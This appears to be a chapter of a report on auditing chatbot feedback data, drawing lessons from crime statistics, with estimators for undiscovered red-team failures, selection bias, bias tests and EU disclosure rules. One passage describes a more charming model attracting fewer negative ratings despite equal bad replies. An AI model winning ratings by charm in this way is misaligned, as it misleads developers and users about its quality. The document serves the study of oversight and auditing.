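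Reading behaviour can add evidence, but it is easy to misinterpret. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of replies before choosing between them. Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to reread, while those who disagreed were more likely to switch back and forth between the replies at least twice. The researchers interpreted this switching as a sign of indecision. An automatic filter that treated it as suspicious could remove people who were thinking carefully about a difficult choice.

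Someone who copies a chatbot's choices can pass many of these checks, because the choices may stay the same when a pair is repeated and need not favour the first reply. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 32 percent of the researchers who had seen AI-written answers named high similarity between workers' answers as a clue. Most of the researchers who had seen such answers excluded them, 27 percent kept them with a warning label, and 14 percent kept them without special treatment.

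Zhang and colleagues propose a method that is better suited to a choice between two replies. It gives no credit for agreement that an AI label could explain, and it scores each annotator, so a developer can see whether a few people or most of the workforce added little beyond the AI's answers. A low score doesn't prove copying, because an honest annotator with unusual tastes may also rarely agree with others.

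## Estimating what was never recorded

A search for suspicious labels can't find a harmful reply that nobody noticed, just as a sample of police files can't include a burglary that nobody reported. To estimate how many such cases there are, researchers need either information from outside the records or assumptions about how people found the recorded cases.

### Asking victims instead of the police

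In England and Wales, interviewers ask around 31,000 people aged 16 or over about crimes they experienced in the previous 12 months, whether or not they told the police. ONS's *Crime in England and Wales QMI* (2026), a methods report from the UK's national statistics office, estimates that victims reported about 42 percent of the comparable crimes. Changes in police recording rules don't affect the survey.

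The inspectorate's recording rate of 94.8 percent covers only crimes that people reported. If victims report 42 percent of crimes, as in the survey, and the police record 94.8 percent of those, about 40 percent of crimes reach the files. This figure is rough because the survey and the inspections cover somewhat different crimes and periods.

Reporting also varies by crime. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* gives reporting rates of 73 percent for robbery and 24 percent for rape and sexual assault. At those rates, a city with 1,000 of each would have at most about 730 robberies and 240 rapes and sexual assaults in its files.

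Victim surveys have their own gaps. The one in England and Wales leaves out homicide, crimes against businesses, and crimes against people who don't live in households. People also forget minor incidents, hide violence by a partner, or misdate an older crime to the last 12 months, which is known as telescoping.

Researchers can measure how much victims leave out by interviewing people whom the police already know to be victims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Methods Test of Known Crime Victims* (1972) started with 620 names from police files. Nobody told the interviewers where the names came from. They reached 394 of the victims, of whom 74 percent mentioned the crime. The rate was 90 percent for burglary but 48 percent for assault. Among victims of violent crime, 75 percent of those attacked by a stranger mentioned it, compared with 4 of the 18 attacked by a relative.

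With those rates, a survey of a town with 100 burglaries and 100 assaults would find 90 of the burglaries and 48 of the assaults, making burglary look almost twice as common as assault. The real gap may be larger, because everyone in the San Jose test was already known to the police. Victims who told nobody may be less willing to tell an interviewer.

Fewer people now agree to take part in the surveys. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, reports that the response rate for the US survey fell from close to 90 percent in 1993 to about 49 percent in 2024. The latest rate in England and Wales is 48 percent. ONS says its review found little effect on the reliability of the estimates, but the survey temporarily lost its official accreditation in 2022, partly because of falling response. The UK's statistics regulator, OSR, recommends in *The quality of police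 recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) that ONS work with the police inspectorate to investigate why the survey and police records diverge.

A developer could estimate what its feedback data missed by using a sample of users or conversations collected independently of the vendor. It could ask randomly chosen users whether the chatbot had recently given them a harmful or badly wrong answer, or pay outside assessors to read randomly chosen conversations. Users know what they wanted but may not notice an error such as a dangerous dose of a drug. Assessors may catch such an error without knowing what the user needed.

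The developer could also repeat the San Jose test. It could take 200 conversations in which experts had confirmed a serious error and include the users from those conversations in the survey, without telling the interviewers which users they were. If 50 of them mention the error, the survey catches about a quarter of such errors, and 30 similar reports from other users would suggest about 120 errors among those users.

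### Two red teams and their overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults their inspectors missed.

Two red teams could do the same. If the first finds 60 kinds of failure and the second finds 50, with 20 in common, the second team has found a third of the first team's list. If it has also found a third of all the kinds that exist, the total is:

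60 × 50 / 20 = 150

The teams know of 90 kinds between them (60 + 50 − 20), so about 60 remain undiscovered. This estimate is rough. Even if the true total is 150, the overlap could easily be 15 or 25 by chance, which would give estimated totals of 200 or 120.

The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that no kind of failure is especially easy for both to find. Using the same guideline can break these assumptions. Suppose it directs both teams to the same 75 of the 150 kinds, and neither looks for the rest. If they still find 60 and 50, they should have about 40 in common (60 × 50 / 75). The estimate is then 60 × 50 / 40, or 75. Together the teams would have found 70 kinds and would think they had almost finished, although 80 remain. Two teams with different guidelines can make the same mistake if both find the obvious failures and miss the obscure ones.

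Dividing the work has the opposite effect. If one team concentrates on medicine and the other on computer security, they may find only five of the same failures, and the estimate rises to 600. The overlap also shrinks if the second team starts after the developer has fixed the failures the first team found.

Someone also has to decide when two teams have found the same failure, since one may write "wrong dose" and the other "unsafe medical advice". Missing five of the 20 matches would raise the estimate from 150 to 200.

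### What the rare finds reveal

A developer with only one log can look at how often each kind of failure appears in it. If nearly every kind has appeared many times, few are probably left to find. If many have appeared only once, there are probably more. The statistician Anne Chao turned this idea into an estimator in 1984. One version is:

estimated total = S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

S is the number of kinds found so far, f₁ is the number seen exactly once, and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If a log contains 90 kinds, with 30 seen once and 14 seen twice, the estimate is 90 + (30 × 29) / (2 × 15), or 119. The estimate tends to be too low, so it is safer to read it as "probably at least 119".

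*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme treated the inputs as captured animals and the bugs or other behaviours they revealed as species. The number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs, estimates the chance that the next input will reveal something new. If 30 species were each seen once in 10,000 inputs, that chance is about 0.3 percent.

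Böhme ran a fuzzer on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more testing, even though the fuzzer used earlier discoveries to choose new inputs.

Human attackers may cause more trouble, because someone who finds a failure and immediately repeats it ten times makes a rare find look common. If everyone did this, f₁ would be zero, and both formulas would imply that nothing was left to find. Counting how many attackers found each kind of failure, instead of how many attacks succeeded, would avoid much of this problem.

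The estimate also depends on who is searching. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) point out that a fuzzer's log can't show how often users will meet a new bug, because a fuzzer doesn't use software as people do. They instead apply the same formula to users' reports, which must include every encounter, including repeats. If the reports are reduced to one entry per bug, the formula gives a useless estimate of 100 percent.

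The result they call an upper bound is one only on average. In simulations with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the average estimate was 8.1 percent and the average true value was 7.7 percent, but the estimate was below the true value in 43 percent of samples. A developer has only one sample, so it should allow a margin above the estimate.

### Have researchers tried this on language models?

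Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate of how many kinds of failure a language model has. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) notes that existing lists of model errors give the final number of categories but not how that number grew as researchers examined more failures.

The closest studies count other things:

- *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) repeatedly asked models to name theorems and diseases, then estimated how many more they knew. Including the unseen theorems changed the ranking of the models.
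- Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, used Chao's estimator to work out how many useful pieces of a prompt their search had missed. They caution that the estimate covers only what their search methods could have found.
- *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) put one question to a model 15 times and tried to predict how many new meanings would appear in five more answers. Chao's estimator predicted too many, but it is designed to estimate the total number of meanings, so this wasn't a fair test of it.

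There may be no meaningful total to estimate. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that undiscovered software vulnerabilities are essentially unlimited in practice. Chatbot failures are also easy to subdivide. If the same attack works in Welsh and Polish, one analyst may count one kind of failure and another may count two. The chance that the next conversation will reveal a new kind of failure also depends on how analysts categorise failures, but estimating it doesn't require a finite total.

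These formulas need observed failures, so they can't be applied to a test that finds none. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind. Someone might think a model is equally likely to give a harmful reply to 1 in 1,000 test prompts or to 1 in 2,000. If they run 520 prompts and see no harm, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50 to about 44 percent. If the two rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, it would fall to about 7 percent.

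Better attacks can help distinguish a safer model from a worse one more than additional prompts can. If a red team would break the worse model 90 percent of the time and the safer one 10 percent of the time, a single failed attempt would reduce the probability that the model being tested is the worse one from 50 to 10 percent. But developers rarely know these success rates, and an attack that works equally well on both models can't distinguish between them.

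### When the group affects what gets recorded

Missing cases can also distort comparisons between groups. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows how this happens when police decide whom to stop and record only the stops.

In a simplified case, police have 100 serious and 100 minor encounters with each of two groups, A and B. They record every serious encounter, but they stop the person and record a minor encounter only when the person belongs to group B.

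| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious encounters | 100 recorded, force in 20 | 100 recorded, force in 20 |
| Minor encounters | 100 unrecorded, no force | 100 recorded, force in 5 |
| Force rate in the records | 20% | 12.5% |
| Force rate in all encounters | 10% | 12.5% |

An analyst with only the records would think that police were gentler with group B. Controlling for seriousness doesn't solve the problem. Officers used force in 20 percent of serious encounters with each group, so the bias seems to disappear. But that comparison leaves out the five people in group B on whom officers used force in encounters they would have ignored in group A.

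Knox and colleagues reanalysed about 5 million pedestrian stops in New York from 2003 to 2013. The usual method implied that 10 percent of the force used against Black and Hispanic civilians would not have occurred if they had been white. Correcting for selection raised the estimate to 39 percent. The correction relies on earlier research suggesting that about a third of the stops were discriminatory, and on the assumption that officers encountered Black, Hispanic and white civilians in otherwise comparable circumstances. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026), in *Corrigendum*, report a coding error that slightly changes some of their other estimates for Black civilians but not their conclusions.

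Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic about such records. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, they argue that the records can support a useful estimate if the groups are comparable once the analyst accounts for the recorded facts, and they illustrate this with a prosecutor's charging decisions. *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, a reply to an earlier version of that paper, argues that this condition holds only if opposing biases happen to cancel out. The condition fails in the simplified case above, because half of group B's recorded encounters are minor and none of group A's are.

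A better solution is to count the encounters that police didn't record. Knox and colleagues suggest using highway cameras to sample every passing car, then matching number plates to police records. A chatbot developer can do this more easily, because its system produces every reply.

Voluntary user ratings have the same weakness as the police records if the quality or style of a reply affects whether anyone rates it. Suppose an old and a new model each give 1,000 replies, 100 of them bad, and users who rate a reply always rate it negatively if it is bad and positively if it is good. With the old model, users rate 20 percent of the bad replies and 2 percent of the good ones. The new model is more charming, so they rate 5 percent of the bad replies and 4 percent of the good ones. Negative ratings fall from 53 percent of all ratings (20 of 38) to 12 percent (5 of 41), although the new model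 gives just as many bad replies. Having assessors judge a random sample of all the replies would reveal that the new model is no better.

Logs that keep only successful attacks can mislead in the other direction. Imagine that 1,000 attacks on a model produce 20 severe failures and 80 minor ones. After a safety update, another 1,000 attacks produce 15 of each. Severe failures have risen from 20 to 50 percent of the log, so the model seems to have become more dangerous. But the share of all attacks that caused severe failures fell from 2 to 1.5 percent.

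### Testing for unequal standards

A later fact can sometimes show whether a decision was justified. When police search a car, for example, they either find illegal goods or don't. An outcome test compares how often searches succeed for different groups. If officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers, searches of Black drivers should succeed less often.

Knox and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate discrimination in stops. If police find evidence of a crime in 10 percent of stops of white people but only 7 percent of stops of Black people, discriminatory stops could explain the gap. If the other stops of Black people also produce evidence 10 percent of the time, discriminatory stops must make up at least 30 percent of all stops of Black people to lower the average to 7 percent. Their share would be 30 percent if they never produced evidence, and larger if they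 sometimes did. Using an earlier study's figures for how often stops in New York produced evidence, Knox and colleagues calculated that at least 34 percent of stops of Black civilians were discriminatory.

But average success rates can suggest bias where there is none. Suppose officers search anyone with at least a 10 percent chance of carrying illegal goods:

- In group A, they search 100 people with a 10 percent chance and 100 with an 80 percent chance, so 45 percent of searches succeed.
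- In group B, they search 100 people with a 10 percent chance and 100 with a 20 percent chance, so 15 percent succeed.

The officers apply the same standard to both groups, but the averages differ because group A includes more obvious cases. Averages can also hide real bias. Officers might search people in group A only when the chance of success is at least 20 percent, but search people in group B when it is at least 10 percent. If they search 100 people at 20 percent and 100 at 40 percent in group A, and 100 at 10 percent and 100 at 50 percent in group B, the average success rate is 30 percent for both groups.

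A threshold test is meant to estimate the standard itself. It combines how often officers search each group, how often those searches succeed, and a statistical model of how suspicion varies within each group. The result depends partly on that model, because nobody observes the officers' suspicion directly. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017), a study of more than 60 million US stops, used a threshold test and found evidence that police still searched minority drivers on weaker grounds after states legalised marijuana.

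These tests suit labels about facts that can be checked. If annotators flag replies as containing false medical information, experts can check the claims. Suppose they find false information in 80 percent of the flagged English replies and 50 percent of the flagged Spanish ones. The annotators may have flagged Spanish replies on weaker evidence, or the Spanish replies may have included more borderline claims.

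Most harm labels cannot be checked against a later outcome. No later event settles, for example, whether a joke about a religious group was harmful or merely rude. A second panel could review the flagged jokes, but its verdict would be another judgement. If the panel shares the annotators' prejudice, it will confirm their flags at the same rate for every group, so comparing those rates will not reveal the prejudice.

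For these labels, a developer can test for unequal standards without outcome data. It can write two versions of a reply that differ only in the group they mention and randomly assign annotators to judge one or the other. If annotators flag the version about Muslims as harmful 60 percent of the time and the version about Christians 40 percent of the time, they are treating the two groups differently. The developer still has to decide whether the difference is justified, since the same joke can have different implications for different groups.

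## What records and what independence an audit needs

A developer could run most of these tests on its own data, but an outsider usually can't, because the developer decides which records to keep and who may see them. The police in England and Wales have much less control over their records.

### Why outsiders can check police records

When someone phones the police about an assault, the call leaves a record before any officer has decided whether it was a crime. In 2024 the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), the UK's statistics regulator, reviewed how police forces go on to record crimes. The force uses published counting rules to decide whether to record a crime, and how many, and has 24 hours to do so. If officers later want to cancel the record, the force's crime registrar, a specialist accredited by the national College of Policing, makes the final decision. The police inspectorate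 can then review a sample of cases and reach its own decisions. It has statutory powers, so it doesn't depend on the force's goodwill.

The registrar still works for the force, so is only partly independent. Forces now try to protect that independence by separating the people who record crimes from the people who monitor performance, a separation one force called a "sterile corridor".

Most of the organisations further along the chain can't tell whether the police recorded the right crime. The Home Office checks the data it receives from forces, but OSR found that it knew little about how forces check their own records. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which publishes the figures, doesn't receive individual records and can only check that the totals look consistent. A developer that gets finished labels and an agreement rate from its vendor is in much the same position as ONS.

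That leaves the inspectorate, which examines about three months of each force's records roughly every three to five years. A good result can go out of date between inspections. Sussex Police recorded 94.6 percent of reported crime at its 2016 inspection, but 85.6 percent in the 2021–22 round. Devon and Cornwall fell from 93.4 to 84 percent.

### How the crime figures lost their quality mark

In 2014, the regulator removed the National Statistics designation, now called accredited official statistics, from police recorded crime. As evidence for the decision, OSR cites the inspectorate's finding that a fifth of reported crimes were missing, a growing gap between police figures and the national crime survey, and criticism from two parliamentary committees. One of those committees also criticised the UK Statistics Authority, the regulator's parent body, for a "long-standing failure" to examine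 the figures thoroughly.

ONS kept publishing the figures, but without the mark. To get it back, ONS had to publish more about how it processed and checked the data, explain the data's weaknesses to users, and respond to regular audits. The inspectors were finding so many crimes missing from the records that ONS asked to postpone any reassessment. Only the homicide statistics, which come from a separate and more detailed database, regained the mark, in 2016.

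The 2024 review gave OSR more confidence in the records, but OSR still made ten recommendations that it wanted addressed before any reassessment. It asked the Home Office to find out how each force checks its data and how the forces' different computer systems affect the data. It asked ONS to tell users more about these matters, and asked all the organisations to share what they know.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) published a plan in February 2025 that responded to each recommendation. By July 2026, according to its *Improving crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026), ONS had expanded its user guide as recommended but was still carrying out the plan. Its *Crime in England and Wales*, released on 22 October 2026, still labels police recorded crime as official statistics without accreditation. ONS reports that the crime survey lost its own accreditation in 2022 and regained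 it in October 2024.

It is hard to say how much losing the mark improved recording, because regular inspections returned in the same year. All nine forces that OSR interviewed said the inspections had been instrumental in improving it, and some had rebuilt their recording departments after a bad result. The mark probably matters more to readers, who can see at a glance from its absence that the regulator has doubts.

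### What the public feedback datasets contain

Human feedback data has no equivalent of the inspectorate or the quality mark, so outsiders depend on what developers and researchers choose to release. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset is the best-known release but one of the least useful for an audit, because it gives the preferred and rejected conversations without identifying which annotator made each choice.

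Some newer datasets include more detail about individual ratings. PRISM links each rating to a numbered participant and that person's survey answers, which let Ghafouri and colleagues find people who contradicted themselves. DICES, a collection of safety ratings released by researchers at Google and elsewhere, also gives each rater's number and demographic details. HelpSteer3, from the chip maker Nvidia, includes separate scores from up to three annotators for each pair, with written reasons. But it doesn't link each annotator's choices across pairs, so researchers can measure disagreement but can't tell whether the same people keep causing it.

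The table compares what each audit needs with what these datasets and Anthropic's red-team release provide.

| Audit | Records needed | What the public datasets provide |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a sample again | Every pair shown, including skipped and rejected ones; the original order and form; the guideline edition | The texts, but not a full list of discarded pairs or a guideline edition for each label |
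| Record linkage | One number per pair across separately kept display, payment and review logs | Labels without the matching logs |
| Test for a sudden break | The time of each label; dates of changes to the guideline, pay, form and model | Times in some datasets, but no full history of changes |
| Bunching test | Exact start and finish times; thresholds in force; removed annotators' records | Not enough to test a vendor's thresholds |
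| Differences between annotators | Annotator numbers, individual labels and the rule for assigning pairs | Annotator numbers in PRISM, DICES and the red-team release; separate scores without numbers in HelpSteer3 |
| Estimating unseen failures | All attempts, including unsuccessful ones; attacker numbers; an independent sample of ordinary use | Attempts and attacker numbers in the red-team release, but no matching sample of ordinary use |

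A gap in the records isn't always a fault. PRISM was meant to collect people's own opinions, so there was no reason to have a reviewer correct them. But researchers can't learn from any of these datasets how often reviewers at a commercial vendor overturn honest choices.

Developers disclose much less about the data behind their products. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, don't contain enough information to fill in a single row of the table, although both companies may have the information for every field.

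### What European rules require

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of older models have until August 2027. The form is compulsory, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says that the summary should cover data from every stage of training, including alignment, but the template requires little detail about feedback data. Human labels that the provider commissioned belong under "other sources of data", where the provider ticks yes and writes a description in its own words. There is no field for the annotation guideline, the number of annotators, their pay or how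 often they agreed. Feedback from AI judges goes in a separate section, where the provider mainly identifies the models that produced it.

The question about size doesn't help either, because the template groups all text into three very broad ranges. Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read) and on a million preference labels of 1,500 tokens each. The labels add 1.5 billion tokens, or 0.01 percent. The developer would tick "more than 10 trillion" with or without the labels, even though they may have shaped the model's manner more than any other data.

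In another section, the provider states whether it trained on users' interactions with the model. A reader could not tell from a "yes" that the provider had started rewarding replies that users gave a thumbs-up, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* asks for a little more. Its Transparency chapter, by Oliver and Bommasani (2025), includes a form on which companies describe the "methods and resources used to annotate data". The recommended 300 words must also cover how the company obtained and selected its data and generated any synthetic data. Only the EU's AI Office and national authorities can see the answer, and they must request it and state a legal basis and purpose. Companies must keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release, but the chapter doesn't require them to keep the labels.

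The form doesn't mention annotation guidelines, but companies that sign the code agree to provide any additional information the AI Office needs for its work, so the office could perhaps request a guideline that way. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* welcomed the item on annotation and called for more information about the labour involved.

Many providers were slow to publish even the basic summary. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. When enforcement began in August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that no provider had named the websites it collected text from, although the template asks for them. The lab's *GPAI Training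 Transparency* later counted 80 summaries and still found vague and incomplete answers. Providers that leave out a list the template asks for are unlikely to give much detail in response to an open question about human labels.

The AI Office can fine a provider for a bad summary, whereas OSR cannot fine a police force. But the AI Office's stated task is to check whether the provider filled in the template correctly. Nobody has asked it to take a sample of records and decide the cases again, as the inspectorate does.

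### Privacy, trade secrets, gaming and cost

Releasing annotator ID numbers could expose the annotators. Suppose 40 annotators, about as many as OpenAI had in 2022, are each described by one of five age bands, two sexes and four levels of education. That gives 40 possible combinations for 40 people, so many annotators would have a combination nobody else shared. Anyone who recognised one of them could then read everything that person had said in the dataset about religion, politics or sex.

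Statistical offices had to protect privacy while sharing tax and health records with researchers long before AI developers faced the same problem. One solution is a secure research facility, where approved researchers analyse records with names removed on a system they can't copy from. Staff check each table for details that could identify someone before releasing it. A developer could offer the same access to its labels. This would not protect annotators from their own vendor, which already knows who they are and might dismiss people whom an audit had flagged by mistake. The access agreement would have to forbid the vendor from using the results that way.

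Developers also have a reasonable claim to secrecy. A guideline may contain lessons about what goes wrong that took years and a lot of money to learn, and a rival could quickly copy it. The European Commission accepted this argument and designed the template to protect the precise way providers curate their data. But the argument is much weaker against showing the guideline to an inspector bound to confidentiality than against publishing it. Police inspectors read files that name victims but publish only the error rates. Such access works only if the developer can't veto the findings, as OpenAI could have vetoed METR's report.

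Some people worry that published rules are easier to game. An auditor can respond by keeping the sample and the test items secret, but annotators have to know the guideline to do their jobs. OSR heard that some police forces record doubtful crimes for fear of failing an inspection, but keeping the rules secret would not have helped, because officers also have to know them.

The cost of an audit depends on the task. If assessors and a fresh panel each judge 1,000 ordinary pairs, at five minutes a pair, the work takes about 167 hours. At $35 an hour, that costs roughly $5,800 before training and management, or a little over 1 percent of a $500,000 labelling contract. Expert work costs much more. If a task takes three hours and the expert earns $100 an hour, judging 1,000 tasks once costs $300,000. A sample of 100 would cost $30,000, but if 90 percent of the answers were correct, the margin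 of error would be about 6 percentage points either way.

### What a developer can do alone

Without anyone's permission, a developer can store each original label beside the reviewer's change, date its guidelines, and put its checkers in a department that isn't responsible for agreement rates. Gloucestershire Constabulary did something similar. It greatly enlarged the unit that records crimes, trained the new staff, and placed two auditors in a department independent of the rest of the force. Its recording rate was 86 percent in 2021 and 97.6 percent in 2023, but the counting rules changed, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

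A developer can also run experiments that no outsider could, such as changing the bonus for a randomly chosen half of its annotators. If it wants to find its own mistakes, such experiments probably provide the best evidence available to anyone.

A developer can't easily prove to others that it has shown them everything. Suppose three vendors each supply 10,000 labels, of which 96, 94 and 71 percent turn out to be correct. The overall rate is 87 percent. If the developer left out the third vendor, it could publish 95 percent, and every number in its report would be accurate. To catch this, an auditor would have to draw the sample from the developer's systems, have a legal right to the discarded records, and be free to publish the result.

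Even that auditor would rely largely on logs made by the developer and its vendors. No outside office holds a second copy of these logs, the way a court office did for Connecticut's traffic tickets. The closest substitute may be the annotators' own pay statements and their memories of what their managers told them to do, so an inspector should be able to interview annotators without a manager in the room.

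Outsiders with no access can still question users, or pay people who have never seen the guideline to compare a model's replies. If these people consistently dislike something the model does, the developer has a problem to explain. Only the internal records could show whether the problem came from the guideline, the bonus, a reviewer or something outside the feedback data.
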